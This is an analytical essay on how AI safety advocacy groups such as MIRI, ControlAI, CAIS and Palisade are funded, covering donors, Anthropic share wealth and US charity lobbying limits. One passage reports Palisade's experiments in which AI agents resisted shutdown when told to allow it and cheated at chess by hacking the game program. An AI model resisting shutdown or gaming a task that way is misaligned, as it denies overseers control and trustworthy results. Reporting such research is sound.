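Moskovitz has taken the danger from AI seriously for years. He dropped research on the moral status of AI systems partly because he thought it encouraged people to see AI safety as being about conscious machines turning on their makers. He wrote that this is only one of "a wide variety of ways AI can result in catastrophe". In 2025 he stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company, partly because of AI safety and philanthropy, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*.

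Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, gave the fullest recent statement on regulation. She told Forbes India that early accidents had led the US to regulate nuclear power "essentially" out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She thought managing the risks from AI would need coordination across companies and countries. MIRI also wants international coordination, but to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, while Tuna's cautionary example is an industry that regulation stalled for decades. Her remarks support regulating AI but fall far short of supporting MIRI's main demand, and it would be a mistake to read the $10 million as an endorsement of it. Moskovitz does not seem to have commented publicly on MIRI's book.

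The couple also have a financial connection to the industry MIRI wants to stop, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, which Tuna said was partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November. A later Forbes estimate put it at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. If MIRI succeeded, the couple's philanthropy would probably have less money to give. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it served Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is evidence against the suspicion that he personally rules out groups that threaten Anthropic, but it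 is little evidence of how Coefficient Giving's staff chose.

### Employees of AI companies

Many more large donors may soon appear. In 2025 Anthropic let longer-serving staff sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 current and former employees were allowed to sell up to $6 billion in total. Anthropic then went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company matches employees' gifts of stock with more stock, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

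Wealthy individuals' gifts to advocacy have so far come to light mostly through election law. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, must name their donors. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that six individuals had given directly to three super PACs linked to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that supports AI safeguards. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. The largest donor of the six gave $500,000 and worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Public First Action had also passed the super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it didn't name. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's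 chief executive.

All of these gifts went to election spending, and none to a research group that had taken up advocacy. Employees may also have given privately to such groups, since charities don't have to publish their donors' names. But in March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggested that MIRI and PauseAI were unlikely to get much from sales of Anthropic stock, and quoted a prediction that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had written that employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review AI companies' safety claims. Those nonprofits can do their work while the companies keep building, whereas MIRI wants the companies to stop.

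In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved, and that none of the money would go to lobbying or political donations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). The rule as reported wouldn't exclude a charity's public communication or policy research. Anthropic hadn't yet explained how it would govern the fund, so it is unclear whether groups like MIRI could receive money from it.

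### Could the money go to too few groups?

In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, Anton Leicht argued that the new money could do harm if it arrived before there were enough organizations to fund. Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups with experienced political staff and reputable super PACs. Newly rich employees would either give these groups more than they could use well, inviting a backlash, or hold off giving. He thought the concentration would be self-reinforcing, because groups that get money build the connections and track records that attract more.

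Leicht's main example was a draft bill by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI standards centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the exchange, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thought these groups had made two reasonable bets, that waiting would bring a better deal and that a very broad alliance was worth keeping. But he objected that nearly the whole movement had made the same bets, so a politician who cared about safety but wanted a different compromise would find no organised support.

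Leicht acknowledged that he liked the bill but thought it would probably have failed anyway, so its failure doesn't show that concentrated funding prevented the movement from getting a law passed. But the shortage of groups he described is real, and the Center for AI Policy had closed a year earlier for lack of money. He proposed building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. That might not help MIRI much, since he wanted groups that could bargain over legislation, and MIRI considers cautious political compromise inadequate.

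### Did gifts rise after the autumn of 2026?

Public attention rose. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and people viewed his post more than 170 million times, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Lawmakers had already become more receptive because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Nate Soares as saying that about six representatives joined a meeting planned with one. Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention.

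There is much less evidence about money. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) called AI safety PACs a major funding force. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC that had started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter. But the quarter ended on September 30, only a few weeks after Coxon resigned, so most of it came too early to show his effect. These are also election funds, and donors who want to influence an election have a reason to give just before it, whatever else is in the news.

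The best evidence suggests, however, that ordinary advocacy groups had not yet received a large wave of donations. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and needed money within weeks. Gates had founded such a group and was appealing for support, so the post isn't neutral evidence, and it doesn't compare gifts before and after September. But people raising money for these groups would probably have noticed a large wave of donations. The restrictions on Anthropic shares may explain part of the delay, since many of the employees most likely to give couldn't yet use most of their wealth.

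### What it means to depend on a few donors

MIRI can now hire without worrying about next year's appeal, but it may struggle to keep the extra staff. If it repeated the December appeal every year and raised $3.4 million each time, including SFF's match, it would still be $4.6 million short on an annual budget of $8 million. The two large gifts would fill that gap for almost three years, or just under two if the new money encouraged MIRI to spend $10 million a year. MIRI would then need another very large gift, or it would have to shrink. The cryptocurrency donor of 2021 made that gift last by limiting how much MIRI could spend each year. MIRI has mentioned no such limit this time.

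The gifts also make MIRI more independent for now, because a donor who dislikes a campaign can't take back money already given. A group comes under pressure when it hopes for a second gift. Moskovitz has said that he feels responsible for what he funds, and MIRI is blunt as a matter of policy, so a falling-out is easy to imagine, though there is no sign that he has asked MIRI to change anything. In 2024 he said he hoped to see everything funded by "a more diverse group of actors", which would spread both the expense and the criticism. By that standard, MIRI's new funding is badly balanced, because 61% of it comes from him.

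A donor's controversies can also affect the groups they fund. In September 2026 a Substack post with nearly 5 million views alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares gave groups he funded a conflict of interest. Protos reported the claims without checking them. Moskovitz answered that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought "no personal benefit". The allegation was about a journalism charity and an organisation that evaluates AI models, but an opponent could try the same argument against MIRI, even though MIRI wants to end the business that gives the shares their value.

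Money from AI employees would add more donors without removing this connection to the industry. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings. A crash in those companies' shares would reduce what many donors could give at once, so having 20 such donors is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Relying on them would still be safer than relying on FTX's founders was. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned shares, unlike FTX's grants, would not be clawed back.

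Charities in other fields were already careful not to rely too much on one funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare group, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned to avoid this, and that he expected midsize donors to matter a great deal.

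## How did other research groups that took up advocacy raise money?

MIRI could change direction because it already had millions of dollars in donations, whereas Conjecture, the London alignment company, had raised its money from investors. They included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross; the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and released large language models. By 2023 the team had grown from four people to at least 22.

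### Why Conjecture's investors could not simply pay for a campaign

A campaign has no shares to sell, so anyone who funds one is making a gift, with no prospect of a financial return. It would also have been odd for these investors to fund a campaign against building superintelligence, since some of them made their living in AI.

Conjecture could in principle have spent its own money on campaigning. Its founders held most of the voting shares and controlled the board, so investors couldn't have outvoted them, and they told prospective supporters that they meant to keep both indefinitely. But UK company law generally requires directors to work for the company's success on behalf of its shareholders, whoever has the votes. Founders who spent a business's capital on a political campaign would also probably have struggled to raise more.

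People who followed Conjecture disagreed about how much its investors cared about profit. In the discussion of an anonymous review, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, one reader defended the investors as fairly sympathetic people who understood the aim of preventing a catastrophe. Even if that is right, an investor could support Conjecture doing mostly safety research, which might lead to a product, but not want to pay for a campaign to restrict the industry.

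Conjecture's investors probably paid for some advocacy indirectly, because the company employed people who spent some of their time campaigning. While running Conjecture, Leahy spoke to the House of Lords about the risk of extinction in September 2023 and argued the same case at the Cambridge Union a month later. Alfour, another founder, helped Andrea Miotti set up ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour*. But ControlAI itself had to find donors.

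The campaign continued after the company's research ended. The encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy* reports that in March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

### ControlAI's request for $50 million a year

ControlAI has not named its main funders. Longterm Wiki lists no major funder, and reports that around the end of 2025 the group was trying to raise £1 million within a month or two. In April 2026 ControlAI asked for far more. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimated that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), and $500 million about a 30% chance. It described the $50 million figure as very rough and said the right amount could be anywhere from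 $30 million to $80 million.

They didn't say what ControlAI was spending at the time, but judging by their other figures, its 2025 budget was probably below $5 million, so the request was for at least ten times as much. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. Paying each of them $200,000, the top of the range they planned to offer most of the publicity team, would have cost under $3 million. ControlAI's messages had been seen about 200 million times. Buying all of those views at the average YouTube price they quote would have cost $1.8 million, and many of the views were free.

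ControlAI would spend about $16 million of the $50 million on advertising. It would also hire around 18 people to brief members of Congress and six to brief state legislators, and would try to repeat its British campaign in the other G7 countries.

The appeal gave donors numbers they could check, which MIRI had declined to provide. ControlAI counts the lawmakers who publicly support its statement, 120 by then, and the speeches and articles in which lawmakers mention extinction after a briefing. In five months, with roughly one staff member, it had met 18 members of Congress. Miotti and colleagues drew the contrast with MIRI themselves, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was excellent but that nobody can publish a book every week.

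Readers on LessWrong were more skeptical of the odds than of the plan. The original title gave a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, and one reader complained that the only support for this was a footnote saying that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. One author explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. That agreement adds little support, because colleagues who share a view of the world tend to make similar guesses. The authors changed the title.

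Another reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth people hired to meet members of Congress would do. ControlAI expected each to do at least as well as the first, because its materials improve with use and each supporter makes the next easier to win. But the first 18 members to accept a meeting may have been the most receptive. This matters to donors because the case for a tenfold increase depends on later meetings being about as useful as the early ones.

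A third critic thought money spent this way could do harm. Warnings about AI had already led worried people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and the critic expected politicians who learned how powerful AI could become to want it for themselves. One of the authors replied that the entrepreneurs and researchers had acted as they usually do, whereas decisions in a democracy are spread over many people, which favours caution. When another reader observed that politics had worked well for limiting atomic weapons, someone replied that it had also worked very well for creating them.

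### Why ControlAI took only gifts of $100,000 or more

ControlAI said it wasn't set up to receive smaller donations. It also asked people not to give $100,000 if it would significantly affect their finances, so in practice it was appealing to the rich and to institutions. Donors get no tax deduction, because ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) organization in the US and not a registered charity in the UK.

ControlAI turned away at least one willing supporter under this rule. Michael Dickens, who donates to AI safety groups and writes about how he chooses them, called ControlAI his favourite lobbying organization because it published so much about its work. When he got in touch, ControlAI told him about the minimum. If MIRI had applied the same rule to its December appeal, it would have lost most of its roughly 350 donors.

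A reader suggested that a mass movement ought to have hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month, which would also make it more democratic. That many donors could provide tens of millions of dollars a year. But ControlAI had only 180,000 people on its mailing list, and about 2% of them responded when it asked them to contact a lawmaker. If 2% gave $15 a month, ControlAI would receive about $650,000 a year, just over 1% of what it wanted. The total may be even lower, since fewer people will probably give money than send an email. Still, $650,000 would be useful to a group with a budget of a few million dollars, and it would come from many donors, who are unlikely to all stop giving at once.

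### CAIS kept its research and its income

CAIS took on policy work without giving up research, and its charity had a much larger income than Palisade. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* (2026) lists the charity's 2024 revenue as $10,235,085, from its tax filing. That is nearly twice what MIRI expected to spend that year. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists assets of $12.6 million.

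By then policy was part of the charity's ordinary work. The charity paid a policy lead $213,000 and one of its research engineers $192,000. The mission in its filing covers safety research, training more researchers and "promoting safety standards". The separate CAIS Action Fund, which does the lobbying, was much smaller, with revenue of $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ.

CAIS had revenue of $10.2 million in the year after it released its statement on extinction in May 2023, so it is unlikely that donors had abandoned it for speaking to the public. But one year's revenue can't show whether CAIS gained or lost donors when it released the statement. It can also be misleading, because a US charity normally records a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it.

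SFF's 2024 recommendation for CAIS was about 11% of the charity's revenue that year, so most of the money came from elsewhere. SFF recommended $712,000 less in 2025, which would cut CAIS's income by about 7% if the rest held steady. The public copy of a charity's tax filing omits donors' names, so it doesn't show who gave the rest of the 2024 revenue. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy, an early supporter of CAIS, was still contributing that year, or why it stopped if it did.

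### Palisade sold its research to donors as evidence for the public

Palisade's experiments are easy for people outside the field to understand. In 2025 it reported that some AI agents resist shutdown even when told to allow it, and that some cheat at chess by hacking the program that runs the game. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the results, members of Congress cited Palisade's work, and Palisade briefed officials in the executive branch.

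Donors responded quickly at first. Lucidodata's *Palisade Research* lists the group's 2023 revenue as $669,000. Impala's *Palisade Research* lists revenue of $3.2 million for 2024, against an operating budget of $1.5 million, and shows the group's cash rising from $200,759 to $1,945,031 that year. That cash would have covered more than 15 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

No single funder provided half of Palisade Research's 2024 revenue. Grantable's *Palisade Research* lists seven US grantmakers that together gave about $1.7 million that year, roughly half of the total. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, gave the most, at $726,000. Another $430,000 came through three organizations that manage donor-advised funds, so individual donors probably chose Palisade as the recipient. The list omits anyone who gave directly and funders outside the US.

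Open Philanthropy also funded Palisade in June 2024, then recommended two further grants totalling $2,123,463, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research*. Together, those two grants exceeded Palisade's operating budget for 2024, even though Open Philanthropy had been reluctant to pay for advocacy. Its description of the grants covers Palisade's research but not its briefings or publicity. It mentions studying what AI systems can do in order to understand misuse, and how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion might lead to catastrophe. But the grants were for general support, so Palisade could also spend them on briefings and publicity.

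Lisa Thiergart had recommended a similar approach for MIRI in 2024, arguing for empirical work that would persuade officials. Palisade's grants suggest that a research funder would pay for such work, though Open Philanthropy may have made them just because it liked the experiments.

Palisade Research (2025) told donors that, as of December 2025, it had about seven months of spending left, less than half as many as MIRI had when it launched its own appeal. Its cash would have lasted longer a year earlier, so it must have expanded faster than its income. SFF would match donations up to $1,133,000, exactly the sum of the grant and the pledge it had announced for Palisade. So, as at MIRI, even the part that SFF listed as a grant seems to have depended on other people's gifts.

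If donors gave enough to claim all of it, Palisade would have almost $2.3 million. Palisade said this would help it keep running through 2026, hire two to four research engineers and take on two or three people to explain the science to the public. Unlike MIRI, which wanted its December money for growth, Palisade needed some of its money to keep operating until the end of the year.

One of Palisade's donation pages shows $52,667 from four supporters. That would have earned less than 5% of the match, but people could give in other ways, so we can't judge how the appeal went from this total. The total on MIRI's public counter had also looked very low a week before its deadline.

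### Replacing research, adding to it, or starting a new organization

MIRI asked people who had funded its research to fund advocacy instead, and told them openly that it had "pivoted to raising an alarm" (MIRI, 2025). Donors who wanted to fund only research had little reason to keep giving, and could reasonably object if MIRI spent their earlier gifts on advocacy.

Donors to CAIS and Palisade had an easier decision because both groups still did research. A foundation could pay for experiments, and an individual who cared about public opinion could pay for videos. But a gift for research can also free up money for advocacy. If Palisade planned to spend $500,000 of its unrestricted money on engineers and a foundation then covers their salaries, Palisade has another $500,000 for communication. A funder that dislikes advocacy can therefore end up indirectly paying for it, while truthfully saying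 that it supported research. Moskovitz had concluded that critics wouldn't accept an excuse like that from him, but a less prominent donor might be satisfied with it.

Founding ControlAI avoided both difficulties. Nobody had given money to Conjecture as a charity and then seen it used for something else, and the new organization could choose a legal form that suited lobbying. But it began with no reserves, past donors or results. ControlAI was founded in October 2023 and made its appeal two and a half years later. It spent part of that time settling on a subject. One of its first three campaigns was against deepfakes, and it has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

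The distinction can also fade. Conjecture's founders started a separate campaign in 2023, but by the spring of 2026 the company was closing and Leahy was campaigning full-time. This looks a lot like MIRI's change of strategy, except that it involved two organizations.

CAIS had the largest income in 2024 and Palisade won over Open Philanthropy, but that isn't enough to show that adding advocacy to research is the best way to raise money. CAIS also had its statement on extinction, a success that Miotti and colleagues note nobody has repeated. MIRI raised $16.3 million, five times Palisade's 2024 income, after giving up most of its research, though two people gave most of the money. Keeping the research probably widens the range of institutions that can fund a group. It matters less to a rich individual who has already decided that the public needs a warning.

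### Were the advocacy charities short of money?

In 2026, Dickens replied to the forum post that urged donors to pay for lobbying. The post's author thought that charities could raise money much more easily than 501(c)(4) groups, because more kinds of funder can give to them. Dickens thought a group's legal form made little obvious difference, because big funders, apart from a couple such as SFF, disliked advocacy about extinction risk. He named several charities that did advocacy (MIRI, Palisade, PauseAI US and its international counterpart, and "sort of" Lightcone Infrastructure) and said that all of them were funding-constrained except perhaps MIRI.

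The two large gifts that MIRI announced in June confirmed that he was right to make an exception of it. A group is more usefully called funding-constrained if a lack of money is stopping it from doing what it has already planned. The usual definition includes any group that could find good uses for more money. MIRI presumably could, so it might still qualify, but so would almost any ambitious group. ControlAI, for example, can describe uses for $1 billion a year.

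Palisade was also short of money by that test, at least in December 2025, when its hiring and part of its running costs for 2026 depended on the appeal. Dickens's explanation fits Palisade less well, because Open Philanthropy had given it over $2 million. Palisade seems to have run short because it grew faster than its funding.

PauseAI US is a better example of what Dickens meant. Elmore (2024) appealed for donations in November after SFF's main round gave the group nothing. The group had received several of SFF's quick speculation grants and had hardly needed to raise money before, so she was "caught off-guard". Even the big funder Dickens singled out as friendly to advocacy could leave an advocacy group short. The appeal came more than a year before his comment, although PauseAI US was still looking for money in 2025.

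Lightcone was short of money for a different reason. It appealed to the public for funds in December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, it complained that institutional funders had cut back because of political constraints, not because they doubted its effectiveness. Lightcone mainly runs LessWrong and a conference venue, and Good Ventures had withdrawn from the whole rationality community. Lightcone would probably have lost that money even if it had never done any advocacy, so its shortage is weak evidence of how funders treat advocates.

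CAIS wasn't on Dickens's list. Its charity is the most obvious challenge to any general rule that advocacy leaves a group poor, but *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* described its lobbying arm as "actively looking for funding".

Donors who use Dickens's judgment to decide where to give should consider Mowshowitz's warning against giving only where a group would otherwise be in trouble, because this rewards groups for putting their most valuable work at risk instead of protecting it. On that view, Palisade's having seven months of money is a reason to give quickly if its work is good, but it isn't evidence that the work is better than MIRI's.

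## What does a separate lobbying entity change about who can give?

The law lets a 501(c)(4) organization do much more lobbying than a charity, but makes it less attractive to most kinds of donor. Dickens was answering a forum post and agreed with it on both points, but only the post treated a group's legal form as a good guide to where money was scarce.

### How much lobbying a charity can do

The US tax agency, the IRS, defines lobbying fairly narrowly. A charity lobbies when it contacts legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, urges the public to do so, or argues for adopting or rejecting legislation. Legislation includes ballot measures and bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, but not decisions by executive agencies or courts. A charity can also hold meetings and distribute material to educate people about public policy without this counting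 as lobbying.

Much of MIRI's advocacy is therefore probably not lobbying. Telling a senator only about the danger from AI is educational, but asking the senator to vote for a bill is lobbying. A call for a treaty is harder to classify, because the executive branch negotiates treaties but the Senate votes on them. Under IRS rules, talking to an official outside Congress is also lobbying if the official may help write a law and the main purpose is to influence that law.

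By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS decides this case by case, based on the money spent and the time given by paid staff and volunteers. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may have to pay a tax themselves.

Most charities can choose a clearer rule by filing a short form. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that does so may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. For MIRI's planned 2026 budget of $8 million, the first three steps come to $225,000 and 5% of the remaining $6.5 million adds $325,000, for a total of $550,000.

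The IRS describes grassroots lobbying as trying to influence legislation by changing what the public thinks. According to Political Law Briefing (2026), a charity can spend at most 25% of its lobbying allowance on it, so MIRI's limit would be $137,500.

The table applies the same rates to other budgets. Its limits may be slightly too high because they are based on all of a group's spending, and some fundraising costs don't count as spending on its charitable purposes.

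| Charity | Yearly spending | Lobbying allowed | Grassroots part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research, 2024 | $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 |
| MIRI, 2024 | $5.6 million | $430,000 | $107,500 |
| CAIS, 2024 | $7.2 million | $510,000 | $127,500 |
| MIRI, 2026 plan | $8 million | $550,000 | $137,500 |
| Any charity at the ceiling | $17 million or more | $1 million | $250,000 |

Each extra dollar MIRI spends raises its lobbying allowance by five cents, so spending all of Moskovitz's $10 million would add at most $500,000 over several years.

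If MIRI spent $700,000 on lobbying in 2026, $150,000 over its limit, it would owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $37,500. It would risk its tax exemption only if it spent too much on lobbying over a four-year period.

Because this rule measures spending, unpaid work uses very little of the allowance. That helps a charity like PauseAI US, whose volunteers contact their representatives. In June 2026, MIRI asked its newsletter readers to contact their representatives, which would also have used little of its allowance, even if it counted as grassroots lobbying.

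Advertising is a bigger problem for charities. Federal regulations in the eCFR presume that some paid advertisements about highly publicized bills are grassroots lobbying, so a charity can't always avoid the limit on such lobbying by wording an advertisement carefully. ControlAI hoped to spend about $16 million a year on advertising. Some of that might have been purely educational, but a charity could spend no more than $250,000 a year on advertisements that count as grassroots lobbying.

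The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes an absolute ban on charities supporting or opposing political candidates, whether with money or with public statements. A charity may publish a guide to the candidates' views on AI, as long as it doesn't favour any of them.

Unlike a 501(c)(3) charity, a 501(c)(4) organization can make lobbying its only activity, as long as the lobbying serves its purpose. It can also campaign in elections if that isn't its main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010). It may owe tax on its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller, so a group with little investment income owes little.

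### Did charity status hold MIRI back?

MIRI's staff have given charity status as one reason for staying out of policy. In 2023, a LessWrong reader suggested that MIRI start a policy division. A member of its communications team answered that MIRI was "limited by our 501(c)3 status" in how much it could spend on policy work, including salaried employees' time. Bourgon and Yudkowsky each spent some of their time on policy. Otherwise, MIRI worked with allies such as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and gave them technical advice.

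The reader replied that it was fairly easy to set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization as MIRI's policy arm. This is a good answer to the legal problem, but a new entity wouldn't have fixed the other concern, raised by a second staff member, that dealing with policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise".

The first answer also seems to treat more policy work as restricted than the law does. Working out how countries could verify a halt to AI development is policy work, but it isn't lobbying unless it supports particular legislation. MIRI made policy one of its main objectives a few months later and has since raised $16.3 million without changing its legal form. The limit on its lobbying would matter more if Congress were seriously considering a bill that MIRI wanted to pass.

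Charity status may also help explain why MIRI didn't rescue CAIP in 2025. A charity's grant to a 501(c)(4) organization generally counts as lobbying by the charity if the recipient can use the money to lobby. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, about three times what MIRI could spend on lobbying with an $8 million budget.

### Who can give to a lobbying group?

Private foundations face the tightest rules. A foundation owes tax on money it spends on lobbying. It can give to a 501(c)(4) organization only for charitable work, such as a study, and must monitor how the group uses the money. But it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, if it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A foundation could therefore give general support to MIRI, which is a charity, but could have funded only CAIP's charitable work.

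This affects the very rich less than it might seem, because they usually also have money outside their foundations. Moskovitz, for instance, could give his personal fortune to any lobbying group. Coefficient Giving also has a lobbying affiliate under its old name, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Legis1 found that the affiliate had filed two federal lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each listing $110,000 and the same outside firm. Neither report listed a subject, so they don't show whether the affiliate was lobbying on AI.

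It is hard for lobbying groups to get money from donor-advised funds. The sponsor that runs the fund is a charity, and the donor has already taken a tax deduction, so the money has to serve charitable purposes. A sponsor could pay for a 501(c)(4) organization's educational work if it supervised the grant, but most don't allow such grants. Donors therefore have to decide whether they want to fund lobbying before they put money in. An Anthropic employee who moves shares into a donor-advised fund to reduce a large tax bill has mostly ruled out using them for lobbying, even if the employee later decides that lobbying matters most.

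Employer matching has a similar effect. Companies write their own rules, but most programmes match only gifts to charities. If an employer matches one for one, a $5,000 gift to MIRI becomes $10,000, while the same gift to a lobbying group usually stays at $5,000.

Companies can give to 501(c)(4) organizations directly and attach conditions. Individuals can give as much as they like without needing permission from a foundation's lawyers or a fund's sponsor, but they don't get the tax deduction.

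ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) organization in the US, isn't a registered charity in the UK either. That suits its work, because a UK charity can campaign in support of its aims but can't exist mainly to change the law. But ControlAI can't use Gift Aid, which lets UK charities claim an extra 25p from the government for each £1 a taxpayer gives.

### What the lost deduction costs

The forum post worked out what a rich American would lose by giving to a lobbying group in 2026. The donor in its example has an income of $5 million and is choosing between a charity and a 501(c)(4) organization. A gift of $1 million to the charity would cost the donor much less than $1 million:

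| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gift to the charity | $1,000,000 |
| Part the donor can't deduct (0.5% of $5 million) | $25,000 |
| Part the donor can deduct | $975,000 |
| Federal tax saved (35% of $975,000) | $341,250 |
| Cost to the donor | $658,750 |

Giving $658,750 to the lobbying group would cost the donor the same. Both rates in the example are correct. They took effect in 2026 under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 tax law. The law lets people deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. People in the top tax bracket pay 37%, but under the law each dollar they deduct saves them only 35 cents.

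For the same cost to the donor after federal tax, the charity would get $1 million and the lobbying group $658,750, so the lobbying group is the better choice only if each dollar does about 1.5 times as much good there. State taxes can widen the gap in places like California, where many AI company employees live and a deduction can also reduce a state tax bill.

A donor with the same income who gave ControlAI its minimum gift of $100,000 would pay the full amount. The donor could give a charity about $140,000 at the same cost.

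Some smaller gifts cost the donor the same whether they go to a charity or a lobbying group. An engineer who earns $3 million can't deduct the first $15,000 of the year's giving, so giving to a charity saves no tax if the year's gifts total only $15,000. But the engineer could combine several years' gifts into one, which would put most of the money above the $15,000 floor. Most Americans don't itemize their deductions, so they get little or no tax advantage from giving to a charity.

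The calculation applies only to cash gifts. Gifts of shares that have risen in value also involve capital gains tax, so many of the AI employees whom advocacy groups hope to attract would need a different calculation.

### The CAIS Action Fund

CAIS could have done some lobbying through its charity, but it set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization instead. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* dates this to July 2023, two months after CAIS released its statement on extinction. The Action Fund took in $718,870 in its first half-year and spent $139,139, mostly on startup costs.

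The Action Fund grew quickly in 2024. Siviq, a site that reproduces tax filings, lists income of $3,577,153 and spending of $2,394,762. The Action Fund spent more on outside help than on its four employees, including $501,237 for lobbyists and $476,914 for lawyers. It recorded almost all the legal fees as programme work, so most of them probably paid for policy work rather than for running a second organization.

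The charity would have struggled to do this lobbying itself. With a budget of $7.2 million, CAIS would have been allowed to spend about $510,000 on it, and paying the outside lobbyists would have used almost all of that. Any staff time spent on lobbying would also have counted toward the limit.

Much of the Action Fund's work that year was probably on SB 1047, a California bill it co-sponsored that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety precautions. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Getting a bill through the legislature is better evidence of influence than CAIP could offer, although other groups also supported SB 1047 and, because of the veto, it didn't change any company's legal duties.

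Sources disagree about how much the Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The forum post gives $310,000. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) gives $420,000, adding $110,000 for an outside firm, Michael Best, to the $310,000 that the Action Fund reported itself. Longterm Wiki's own fact-check couldn't confirm the figures because its link led only to a search form. The higher total may also count the firm's fee twice, because organizations that employ their own lobbyists are supposed to include payments to outside firms in the spending they report. If the Action Fund did this, $310,000 is the full amount.

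Neither figure is directly comparable with the $501,237 for 2024, which covers both state and federal lobbying but only by outside lobbyists. The drop may simply reflect the end of the California campaign.

The Action Fund had $1.9 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough for about nine months at that year's rate of spending. SFF had recommended $1,621,000 for it in 2024, which would be almost half of its donations for the year if all of it arrived that year. In 2025 SFF recommended less than half as much, which may be why the Action Fund was later looking for money.

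The charity received money from organizations that manage donor-advised funds, a source the Action Fund would have found hard to use. Impala lists two of them, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, among the charity's major funders in 2024. At least some of this money probably came from individuals who had already taken their tax deductions.

A separate organization can also choose a message that suits lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it wants to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against threats to national security, and its priorities include making AI chips in the US. Donors who support CAIS because of its warning about extinction may not want to pay for all of that, though people who find the warning far-fetched may prefer it.

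### Public First Action and its undisclosed donors

The political money available for AI safety is much greater than any of these groups' budgets. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, co-founded Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) organization linked to three super PACs. On June 30, 2026, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, which was more than the $16.3 million MIRI had announced that month.

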